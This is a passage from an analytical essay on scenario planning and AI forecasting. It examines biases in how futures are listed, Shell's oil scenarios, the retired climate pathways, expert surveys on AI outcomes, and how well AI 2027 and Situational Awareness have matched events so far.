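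People underestimate possibilities that are left off a list. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, ending with a category for all other problems. People who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8 per cent of failures to this last category. When the researchers removed several of the main branches, the category should have risen to 46.8 per cent because it now included the missing causes, but people gave it only 14 per cent.

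Writers on catastrophe have broken it down into many possibilities, including engineered diseases, hidden goals and robot armies. If the alternative is a single item such as "we muddle through somehow", readers will probably give it too little weight. Conversely, a forecaster who lists oligarchy, stagnation, mass unemployment and an uneasy balance of power as separate middling futures may give intermediate outcomes too much weight.

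Expertise doesn't remove the problem. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported exercises in which specialists worked through scenarios for the futures of Japan and Canada, including the possible secession of Quebec. As they imagined more possibilities, they raised their probabilities until those for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 per cent. The experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better, were more susceptible than the hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. Open-minded people seem to find more of the scenarios persuasive.

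Scaling down estimates that total more than 100 per cent partly corrects them. If someone gives four mutually exclusive AI futures probabilities of 40, 35, 30 and 45 per cent, the total is 150, and dividing each by 1.5 gives about 27, 23, 20 and 30. The estimates now add up to 100, but scaling can't correct one that is too high relative to the others because its future had a better story, or add a future that is missing from the list.

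### When it makes sense to imagine extremes

Thinking about extreme events more often than they happen can be a good use of limited time, as Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu argued in *Overrepresentation of Extreme Events in Decision Making Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2018). In their account, people estimate how good a choice is by imagining a few of its possible results. If they imagined results in proportion to their probability, they would usually miss a rare disaster that should determine the choice.

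In the earlier example, an extreme outcome had a 5 per cent chance and a loss of 1,000, and an intermediate one had a 45 per cent chance and a loss of 20. If the remaining futures involve no loss, the total expected loss is 59. Someone who imagines four futures at random has an 81 per cent chance of missing the extreme outcome, and would then estimate the expected loss at no more than 20. If the extreme outcome comes up once, the estimate rises to at least 250. The estimate is steadier if the person imagines each future in proportion to its probability multiplied by the size of its loss. The extreme outcome then makes up 50 ÷ 59, or 85 per cent, of the futures imagined.

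To correct for this when judging what is likely, the person has to count each imagined catastrophe for only a fiftieth as much as each imagined muddle, because they were fifty times as ready to imagine it. Lieder and his colleagues argue that with only a few imagined futures, some bias towards extremes will remain, but is worth accepting because the estimates vary much less. They use this to explain why people overestimate how often extreme events happen.

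A scenario team is in a similar position, since it can write only a few stories and may reasonably devote more of them to futures where much is at stake. But scenarios built with intuitive logics normally come without probabilities, so a reader who sees two catastrophes among four stories can't tell how overrepresented catastrophes are, or correct for it.

Some defenders of the method reject the idea of a correction. Wright and colleagues point to the economist George Shackle, who thought that nobody can list all the possible futures or attach meaningful probabilities to them. He proposed asking how surprising each future would be. Unlike probabilities, degrees of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total, so one can add a new future without making the others less believable. This is a coherent way to explore possibilities, but it doesn't help a government choose between spending money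 to prepare for an unlikely catastrophe and for a probable muddle, which requires at least a rough idea of how likely each one is.

The more practical defence is that scenarios exist to stretch people's thinking, and people don't need help imagining a future much like the present. Chermack and colleagues describe a scenario exercise at NASA's Johnson Space Center in which commercial spaceflight was a serious possibility. At a retreat in 2006, the centre's leaders, many of whom thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which reinforced their existing assumptions. Kahn made the general point in 1963, writing that the danger was too little imagination rather than too much.

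A middle scenario can also make the others useless, because busy managers given a high, a medium and a low case tend to treat the medium one as the forecast and plan only for it. An even number of scenarios removes the obvious favourite, which is one attraction of the two-by-two matrix. This is a good reason to avoid a single moderate scenario made by averaging the others, but not to avoid intermediate outcomes altogether. A group could write two or three intermediate scenarios that differ as sharply as the corners of the matrix do. In one, AI might do most of the work while a handful of owners hold power. In another, several countries might limit one another's power, with public services improving in some and collapsing in others. Neither would look like the safe choice, and a government would need a different plan for each.

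## The track record of scenario planning

Defenders of scenario planning often cite different kinds of success as if they were the same. Events may fall within the range of futures a team described. The people who used the scenarios may make better judgments than they would have otherwise. Their organisation may do better, for example by earning more or avoiding a disaster. One of these can happen without the others. A team can accurately describe a coming crisis to managers who then ignore it, and a company can prosper for reasons unrelated to its planning.

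A team can make sure that events fall within its range by making the range very wide. Forecasters guard against this with scoring rules. For a range that should contain the truth 90 per cent of the time, one common score is

width of the range + 20 × (distance by which the truth falls outside it),

and lower scores are better. Suppose one team expects oil to cost between $2 and $5 a barrel, and another expects between $1 and $20. If the price turns out to be $4, the first team scores 3 and the second 19. If it turns out to be $6, the first scores 3 + 20, or 23, and the second still scores 19. Most scenarios come without probabilities, so nobody can score them like this, and a team pays no penalty for covering almost everything.

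### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

The most famous success story is that Royal Dutch Shell foresaw the oil shock of 1973. In 1965 the company had introduced a computerised system that planned its cash flow six years ahead. Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios* that such systems work only while the world stays much the same, so they fail when managers need them most. He cited five prominent American forecasters whose median prediction for 1982 was 2.1 per cent growth, but the economy shrank by 1.8 per cent.

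Shell's longer studies suggested that the oil market would soon favour sellers. The planners looked at each producing country's interests separately. Iran, for instance, would begin to use up its reserves faster than the industry found new oil, so it would gain more from raising prices than from pumping more.

Wack admitted that the first scenarios worked badly. The 1971 set had four: a future without surprises, one in which producing countries tripled their tax on oil, one with low economic growth, and one in which coal and nuclear power took some of oil's market. Each was coherent, and together they covered a wide range, but top managers could not use them. All four also assumed that producers would raise their taxes in 1975, two years after the shock came.

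Shell's scenarios of January 1973 came closer to what happened. In one of the six, called Crisis Scenario, the world responds too late to an energy shortage, oil prices spiral upwards and producing countries nationalise the industry (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013, *Living in the Futures*). The Arab oil embargo began that October. Shell's planners had described something like the shock before it happened, though as one of several possibilities.

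It is less clear that this description changed what Shell did. The company extended scenario planning to its central offices and some large national businesses in 1972, and recommended it to the whole group only in 1973. Tankers and refineries take years to build, so the scenarios had little time to affect them before the embargo. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, write that Shell's later scenarios, though perhaps less farsighted, had a far deeper impact because senior leaders took more ownership of them.

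A better example of influence comes from 1981. After war broke out between Iran and Iraq, other oil companies stockpiled oil, while Shell sold its surplus before prices collapsed. But this is one good decision by one company, and nobody knows what Shell would have done without scenarios. Shell's share of the world's oil and gas production fell from about 10 per cent before the crises of the 1970s to less than 2 per cent by 2013, but that hardly counts against the planners, since no scenario could have stopped governments from nationalising their oil.

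Other Shell scenarios have attracted less admiration. In one from 1977, Carter Miracle, President Jimmy Carter's moral leadership restored the world's confidence. Another from the same year, Relapse, described rising inflation and conflict in the Middle East, and was much closer to what happened. When there are several scenarios to choose from, people can usually find one that looks prophetic afterwards. E&E News' *An oil giant predicted future warming — but missed the virus* reports that Shell's scenario team seems to have missed the coronavirus pandemic entirely, although the company had long known that pandemics were a danger.

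Wilkinson and Kupers, who both used to work at Shell, say that its top managers largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s and that the company nearly closed its scenario operation at least three times. They still consider the operation a success. There is reason for some caution, because most of what outsiders know about Shell's scenarios comes from people who helped write or use them.

Shell's managers, too, tended to favour the middle of three scenarios, so from 1989 the planners normally wrote two. They also tried not to make one future good and the other bad, because they thought managers would learn nothing from a perfect world and refuse to think about a terrible one. The 1995 pair, for example, contrasted a world that rewarded fast-moving individualists with one that rewarded long-term trust between companies and governments. Neither was an extreme outcome, so planners can drop the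 middle scenario without writing only about the best and worst futures.

### Do scenarios improve judgement?

Experiments can separate the effect of scenarios from everything else that happens to a company, but few exist and their results conflict. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker asked business students to estimate quantities such as a company's market share, with a range around each estimate. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, which suggests they had become less overconfident.

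Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, found nearly the opposite. Their 186 participants read one scenario, two scenarios or none, then forecast a quantity over the next fifty years. Reading a scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and reading two did not cancel the effect. But the two experiments measured different things. Someone who widens a range from 10–12 per cent to 5–20 per cent can reasonably feel more confident that the truth lies inside it. Kuhn and Sniezek also had a control group, which Schoemaker did not.

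Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and people who have just finished an elaborate exercise may well feel they decided wisely.

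In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) describe three workshops they ran with experts for American transport agencies. Participants first said which roads, railways and ports deserved investment over the next 30 years. Each then spent a morning on one scenario and heard about the others in the afternoon. At the ocean port, people changed 198 of their 285 judgements, but their average confidence rose only from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent.

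After the morning session, judgements tended to shift in the direction that suited the group's scenario. When a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of the changed judgements about it became more favourable. When a group had found an investment wasteful, 69 per cent became less favourable. Some of this is circular, because the same people judged each investment within the scenario and then again afterwards. Still, it suggests that a single vivid story biases people's judgement in favour of whatever suits that story. Someone who has read only *AI 2027*, or only *A Medium Scenario*, may be biased in much the same way. Experts were least likely to change judgements they were already certain about, revising only 37 per cent of them.

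People did choose more flexibly after seeing several scenarios. In the workshop at a federal agency, 27 experts chose between committing to specific projects and keeping some freedom to decide later. The share of their choices that favoured the least flexible option fell from 65 per cent before the workshop to 50 per cent afterwards. Phadnis and colleagues had no control group, and nobody will know for decades which investments were wise. Flexibility also costs money, so preferring it is only sometimes an improvement.

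Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a business game designed so that players had to abandon their original strategy to succeed, which meant the researchers knew the right answer. Players who had imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and switch to the winning one. The effect was weaker among those who had done very well with the old strategy, although successful people are often the ones an organisation most needs to persuade. The same exercise might have made players do worse in a game where the original strategy stayed best.

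These experiments show that scenarios can change what people think and sometimes make them more ready to adapt. None shows that scenarios help people judge which futures are likely, which they need to do to give intermediate outcomes the right weight.

### Do organisations do better?

By 1981, 38 per cent of the thousand largest American companies reported using scenarios. Popularity is weak evidence that a method works, so several researchers have compared companies that plan for the future with companies that don't.

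In *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) judged in 2008 how well large European companies' methods for anticipating change matched their need for them, then looked at the companies' results seven years later. Schrøder (2018) reports in *Corporate foresight improves company performance* that the well-prepared companies were 33 per cent more profitable than the average and grew three times as fast.

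Measuring preparation first improved on earlier work, but well-run companies may be better at both planning and making money. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 well-run companies with profits of 12 per cent and 100 badly run ones with profits of 6 per cent, and that 60 of the well-run companies and 20 of the others use scenario planning. Even if the method has no effect on profits, users will average 10.5 per cent and non-users 8 per cent, so users will appear 31 per cent more profitable. Rohrbeck and Kum also measured foresight in general, of which scenarios are only one part.

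The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 studies that tried to evaluate scenarios and found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims made about their benefits. It found only one study that had compared scenario use with organisations' results. In that study of British water suppliers and IT consultancies, companies that used scenarios had higher profits, but the more successful companies might just have had more time and money for planning. The review found no study that had gone back to check whether organisations using scenarios ended up with plans that coped better with surprises.

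Scenarios are supposed to help people cope with surprises, but one of the 52 studies found sudden breaks with the past in only half of the 22 scenario exercises it examined, and in none of those that relied on computer models. Another found that 20 studies of American national security from before the attacks of September 2001 mostly extended the worries of the time. These findings support the complaint in the previous section that standard methods produce too few extreme outcomes. They also suggest that these methods may miss some intermediate outcomes, because a future that extends today's trends is only one of the intermediate possibilities.

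Later reviewers have been only slightly more positive. *Scenario planning as organizational intervention* reports too few large studies to combine the results statistically. In *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, Frith and Tapinos (2020) complain that writers assert the method's effectiveness but rarely show how any particular step produces a result. Gökmen's doctoral thesis, *Scenario Planning Effectiveness, Creativity and the Shipping Industry* (2022), found evidence for several of the benefits, but also that scenarios can affect their users in undesirable ways.

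Belinda Wade and colleagues read the public reports of 24 large Australian companies in six industries exposed to climate change, in a study summarised in Chermack and colleagues' introduction to a 2026 special issue of California Management Review. Most of the companies said little about how they had built their climate scenarios or what they had assumed. The companies used such different temperatures and data that investors could hardly compare the scenarios, and only some could point to a definite change in their investments or business. Many seemed to be producing scenarios because they had to report them. A government that required AI companies to publish scenarios might get the same result unless it also asked what each company had changed because of them.

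The other case is NASA's Johnson Space Center, whose leaders in 2006 rejected scenarios involving commercial spaceflight. According to Steven González and Loizos Heracleous, the leaders gradually adopted an idea from one of those scenarios, in which the centre acted as an "integrator" linking NASA with companies and other countries. They formed alliances, created the post of chief technologist and worked more closely with industry. In 2020 a private company, SpaceX, carried NASA astronauts to the International Space Station.

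On this account the scenarios anticipated an important change and eventually influenced an organisation that had dismissed them. But González had worked at NASA for over thirty years and drew partly on his own experience. The centre might have turned to private companies anyway once the Space Shuttle retired in 2011 and official policy favoured them. It is safer to conclude that a scenario may still have an effect after managers first reject it, so a researcher who questions them straight after a workshop may miss lasting benefits and harms.

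### What happened to the climate extremes

Climate science has a much better record to examine, because people measure emissions every year and researchers have published new sets of scenarios regularly since 1990. Each set contains several emissions pathways, from very low to very high. Modelling groups use these pathways to simulate the climate, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, draws on the results.

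In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out the latest pathways in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They called the emissions in the old highest pathway, SSP5-8.5, implausible, citing the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends. In the old lowest pathway, emissions started to fall rapidly in 2020. That didn't happen, so the new lowest pathway is higher.

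Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, an analysis for Carbon Brief, ran the old and new pathways through the same simple climate model:

| Pathway | Carbon dioxide emitted, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming by 2100 (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Old highest | about 7,600 | 4.7 |
| New highest | 3,820 | 3.3 |
| Current policies continue | 2,814 | 2.9 |
| New lowest | 310 | 1.6 |
| Old lowest | about 110 | 1.5 |

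The gap between the highest and lowest pathways has shrunk from 3.2°C to 1.7°C, because the highest fell by 1.4°C while the lowest rose by only 0.1°C. This was the first time in four generations of climate modelling that the highest pathway had come down. The three previous highest pathways all led to warming of between 4.6 and 4.9°C.

*An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions for IPCC reports* (Jiesper Pedersen and colleagues, 2021) compared four successive sets of scenarios with actual emissions since 1990. Global emissions had generally followed a medium to high path in each set, but most of the world had not followed a middling path. Rich countries had mostly followed pathways that emphasised sustainability, while emissions elsewhere had grown much as they did in the scenarios of rapid growth or regional competition.

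A few decades of data are a weak test of a scenario, because pathways that later diverge widely start close together. In 2020, Christopher Schwalm and colleagues pointed out that the world's total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 per cent of those in RCP8.5, the predecessor of SSP5-8.5. They took this as a reason to keep using RCP8.5, at least for studying the next few decades. Six years later, Van Vuuren and colleagues judged SSP5-8.5 implausible for the century as a whole.

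### Which extreme received too much attention?

Critics had said for years that climate researchers relied too heavily on the top pathway. In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (2021), Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie counted thousands of papers that used it between the start of 2020 and mid-2021. Some of these papers called it "business as usual", as though it would happen if nobody did anything new. This looks like a clear case of researchers neglecting intermediate outcomes in favor of an extreme one.

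Florian Jehn and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *Betting on the best case*. They compared how often IPCC reports mention each level of warming with how likely that level was. Warming of 3°C or more was mentioned too rarely for its probability, even before accounting for its more severe effects.

Both findings can be right, because one concerns emissions pathways and the other concerns temperatures. A researcher might use the highest-emissions pathway to estimate crop yields in 2050, when warming would still be far below its 2100 level. Another might use it because a strong change in the climate is easier to distinguish from natural variation. Neither would have studied how people could live in a world 4°C warmer. Researchers can therefore overuse an extreme emissions pathway and still neglect the extreme warming it would cause. People who write about AI could make the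 same mistake if they write constantly about superintelligence but seldom work out how a government would respond to losing control of it.

Severe warming is still possible under the new pathways. In Hausfather's analysis, the new highest pathway has a central estimate of 3.3°C, but the range is 2.6 to 4.4°C because scientists don't know exactly how strongly the climate will respond. If current policies continue, warming could reach 3.9°C by 2100, and there is a one-in-four chance that it will exceed 4°C by 2150. Moderate emissions can lead to extreme warming, just as moderate growth in AI could lead to a permanent loss of human control.

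### Is a retired extreme a mistake?

A pathway at the edge of a range should usually fail to happen, so it is a mistake to treat SSP5-8.5 as a failed forecast. Van Vuuren and colleagues asked for a top pathway "as high as plausible", and they expect people to judge it less likely than those in the interior. If 20 independent scenario sets each had a top pathway with a 5 per cent chance of coming true, we would expect only one of those pathways to do so. If half of them came true, the ranges would have been far too narrow.

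The world can also avoid a bad future by acting. Projected warming under current policies is roughly 1.7°C lower than under the old top pathway. Hausfather estimates that progress in reducing emissions probably accounts for about 0.7°C of the difference, or two fifths. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became cheap, coal use levelled off, and annual investment in clean energy passed $2 trillion. The other 1.0°C arises because the old pathway was never very likely.

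That division is a fair basis for judging the scenario, because attributing the whole 1.7°C to alarmism would ignore real progress, while attributing it all to progress would exaggerate what climate policy has achieved. The 0.7°C does not show that the scenarios themselves worked, since governments and companies also had commercial reasons to develop clean energy.

People misused the pathway by presenting a worst case as the normal course of events, which overstates the damage to expect and the benefit of preventing it. Critics were publishing doubts about the pathway's plausibility by 2017, but the replacement came only in 2026. Modelling teams need years to build and run each set of scenarios, so even well-founded criticism can take most of a decade to have an effect.

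Van Vuuren and colleagues still attach no probabilities to their pathways, because researchers don't widely share the judgements needed to do so. But they have anchored the medium pathway to the policies that existed in 2025, which gives readers a fixed point for comparison. They warn that this pathway isn't a "most likely" future.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

There are several reasons not to infer from the climate record that intermediate outcomes usually happen and that people should therefore discount extreme AI scenarios.

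Carbon dioxide emissions are measured in tonnes, so an analyst can say roughly which emissions pathway the world was on in 2025, and a large body of physics connects those tonnes to temperatures. AI scenarios have no comparable unit for human influence over the state, and no tested model connects an AI system's abilities to the final value of the future. So people who agree on every fact about AI in 2026 may still disagree about whether the world is heading for a muddle or a takeover.

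Energy systems also change slowly, because power stations last for decades. A six-year-old climate scenario is out of date but still usable, whereas an AI scenario of that age at the end of 2026 would predate ChatGPT. If AI scenarios took as long to revise as climate pathways do, most would describe technology no longer in use.

Quiet years are also weaker evidence about AI. The old top pathway required coal use to keep growing for most of a century, so each year of level coal use counted against it. An AI catastrophe might need only one event. Suppose its chance is either 1 or 3 per cent a year. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90 per cent at the lower rate (0.99¹⁰) and 74 per cent at the higher rate (0.97¹⁰). Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would, after ten safe years, lower their probability for the higher rate only from 50 per cent to 45 per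 cent (0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.90)).

Much of the progress on climate came from a safer technology becoming cheaper than a more dangerous one. Cheaper and more capable AI may increase both the benefits and the risks, so there is less reason to expect technological progress alone to remove the worst scenario.

Climate change and advanced AI may also differ in how value varies between the extremes. Almost everyone agrees that 2.5°C of warming is worse than 2°C and better than 3°C, so working on intermediate outcomes needs no special justification. MacAskill and Assadi disagree with the defenders of Dichotomy about whether the long-term value of a future with advanced AI changes as smoothly, and records of past emissions cannot settle that disagreement.

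## What forecasters expect and how AI scenarios have fared

Researchers can ask people what they expect from advanced AI, although nobody can measure the final value of a future with it. Most surveys collect one probability, such as the chance of extinction, and so provide little information about intermediate outcomes. In a few, respondents divide 100 per cent among a full set of outcomes. When those outcomes run from good to bad, respondents assign most of the probability to the ones in between.

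### Five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad

The largest such survey is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which drew answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question told them to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then to spread their probability over five long-run effects on humanity. This is how 2,704 of them answered:

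| Long-run effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, with people flourishing more and more | 10% | 23% |
| Good on balance | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad on balance | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, with humanity dying out for example | 5% | 9% |

The means add up to 100 per cent, with 68 per cent in the three intermediate rows and 32 per cent in the two extremes. The medians add up to only 75 per cent because the middle answer in each row can come from a different person.

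These labels only roughly match the distinction between intermediate and extreme outcomes. The survey's example of an extremely good effect, "rapid growth in human flourishing", could happen in a world that is still far from the best possible, so some of the 23 per cent may belong to intermediate outcomes. A respondent might rate a permanent oligarchy as bad on balance, though it could count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. The neutral answer is the hardest to interpret, since it covers both a world that AI barely changes and one where enormous gains and losses cancel out.

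An average can also hide people who expect extremes. The average would be 32 per cent if every respondent gave the extremes 32 per cent, or if about a third were almost certain of an extreme and the rest almost certain of the middle. The real answers fall between these cases. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 64 per cent of respondents gave some probability to both extremes, and that one in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25 per cent or more. The mean for "extremely good" is more than twice the median because a minority were very hopeful. A typical respondent expected something in between but ruled out neither extreme.

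Forecasters' expectations about how well advanced AI will turn out have changed less than their expectations about when it will arrive. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers gave powerful AI an even chance of being feasible moved from 2060 to 2047. Over the same fourteen months, the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent, according to the journal version of the survey (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Some of that fall may reflect who answered, because the 2023 survey covered six venues rather than two. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had earlier found that experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three, compared with 27 per cent based on the mean answers in 2023.

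### How important will AI be by 2040?

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. In April and May 2026, it asked the panel how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver modelled on the Richter scale. Credit cards are at Level 7, electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10.

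According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave Level 8 a 35 per cent chance on average, Level 9 24 per cent and Level 10 11 per cent, which leaves 30 per cent for everything lower. Superforecasters gave similar estimates of 34, 23 and 8.5 per cent. Both groups had raised their estimates since summer 2025. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought Level 8 was the most likely result rose from 38 to 53 per cent.

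The levels measure how large AI's effect is, not how good it is, so Level 8 can't simply be treated as the middle and Level 10 as the extremes. Level 10 could mean utopia or extinction, and a technology no more important than electricity could still help a dictator take power permanently. The panel was also asked whether AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be good or bad. Some 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters expected a positive effect, compared with 42 per cent of the public. These totals don't show whether the people who expect the largest effects also expect good ones.

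The panel's more specific answers are better evidence that many experts expect a mixture of good and bad effects. About 73 per cent of the experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, and 68 per cent thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. If the same experts answered both questions, at least 41 per cent expected both.

### Five worlds and lesser disasters

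Metaculus asks people to divide their probability among Aaronson and Barak's five worlds. In October 2025, 245 forecasters together gave Futurama 29.9 per cent, AI-Dystopia 26.3 per cent and the utopian Singularia 18.3 per cent, leaving about 25 per cent for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse combined. The two intermediate worlds, Futurama and AI-Dystopia, together received 56 per cent.

The 56 per cent figure predates the mathematical breakthroughs of autumn 2026. It also depends on a forced choice, because somebody will have to decide in January 2050 which world came about, even if people disagree about whether they live in Futurama or AI-Dystopia. The figure may also overstate the chance of an intermediate outcome, because it includes dystopias that nobody could ever escape.

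Few forecasts deal directly with disasters short of extinction. One that does is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. The 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025. They judged that, if the world carried on as usual, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical safeguards, five still exceeded 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

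If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. But the risks overlap, and a single event such as a huge cyberattack could count under several headings, so the implied probability could be much lower. The threshold also covers harms of very different severity, since a loss of $100 billion is far less serious than a million deaths. The study still suggests that these experts expect large partial harms soon, which makes intermediate outcomes look less benign.

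### How the wording changes the answers

In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked some respondents for the chance that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The mean answer was 16.2 per cent, well above the 9 per cent for "extremely bad" in the five-outcome question. A narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it. The five-outcome question also assumed that human-level machines would exist, which should have raised its figure. Some respondents may have counted disempowerment as only bad on balance. People also tend to give an outcome a higher probability when asked about it separately.

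AI Impacts defends the finding in its *FAQ* by pointing to the medians, which were 5 per cent for three versions of the question and 10 per cent for the fourth. These medians reasonably support the claim that a typical AI researcher takes extinction seriously. They are less useful for estimating how much probability is left for intermediate outcomes, because that depends on the means, which varied considerably with the question's wording.

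Answers about dates are even more sensitive to how the question is framed. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the 69-year gap between such similar milestones. They also mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on whether the question included examples of other unlikely events.

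Readers can easily mistake what a forecast means, as a dispute about LEAP shows. *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The post reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 per cent chance and the slow one 28 per cent, which would leave 49 per cent for the moderate one. A commenter who had checked the full report called this inaccurate and thought the institute might have significantly misreported the answers. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, nevertheless repeated the 23 per cent as a probability.

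The institute settles some of its questions by polling its own panel. Its AGI question, for instance, is about the chance that more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. If a question is instead about the share of panellists who will choose each scenario, an answer of 23 per cent is an expected share of votes, not a probability. Someone certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23 per cent of their colleagues to call it rapid.

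Even if 49 per cent is a probability, it partly reflects how wide the moderate category is. The rapid scenario requires four achievements at once, so panellists will assign some of the probability of near misses to neighbouring scenarios. An AI that did everything in the rapid scenario except write great novels would fit none of the descriptions well, and many panellists would probably call that outcome moderate.

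### How accurate was *AI 2027*?

Most scenarios are too vague to score. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, aimed for accuracy and included many dates and quantities, so it is possible to check the early parts of their story. They published it in April 2025 and have since graded it twice themselves. Some of the clearer results, with one comparison from Todd's scoring below, are as follows:

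| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a standard coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
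| China consolidates its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the pace of actual progress with the pace the scenario predicted. For example, if the scenario allowed twelve months for a change that took sixteen, progress ran at 12 ÷ 16, or 75 per cent, of the predicted pace. Across the measurable predictions, the overall figure was about 65 per cent. Most of the descriptive predictions held up, including the prediction that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable.

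That 65 per cent depends on how the graders combined the results. They averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. The result for METR's time horizon varied even more, depending on which curve it was compared with. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses the term for the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given success rate. Progress ran at 66 per cent of the pace in the team's original graph, which contained an error, and at 104 per cent of the pace in a corrected version.

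In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 per cent and used 75 per cent as a working figure. This looks like an acceleration since February, but the two gradings aren't directly comparable, because the team dropped some old predictions from the second, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been especially slow.

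Applying this pace to the scenario's later milestones shifts their dates. The Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, was due 20 months after publication. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, it would take about 27 months and arrive in July 2027. At 60 per cent, it would arrive in early 2028.

This method assumes that history is following the scenario's path and differs only in speed, so its single number can't represent a change of direction. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the scenario's section on mid-2026 was less accurate, because China hadn't concentrated its AI development and the leading American companies were less secure than in the scenario. These errors could affect how the scenario ends, though they hardly affect the 75 per cent figure.

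### Two earlier attempts

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was already known for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story he published in 2021, before ChatGPT. In the post announcing *AI 2027*, he said he had meant to continue the earlier story to AGI and beyond but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. The *AI 2027* team cites earlier forecasting successes as one of its sources. A good record deserves some weight, but many people wrote about AI's future in 2021, and readers remember whoever did best. Because the 2021 story also stops before the outcome is settled, even perfect accuracy would show only that Kokotajlo was good at predicting the approach to AGI.

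*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, made bolder claims. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) left the most important ones undecided. In mid-2026 it marked AGI by 2027 as open, because agents were strong at coding but hadn't been shown to do research from start to finish alone. It also marked a formal US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 as open, and the intelligence explosion and superintelligence as pending.

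A grade given midway through exponential growth can quickly go out of date. The scorecard judged AI revenue to be well behind Aschenbrenner's sketch of about $100 billion a year, but that verdict needed revising within weeks, because OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in July. Whether this meets the sketch depends on whether one company must earn the full amount or several can earn it together.

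### Forecasts that were too slow

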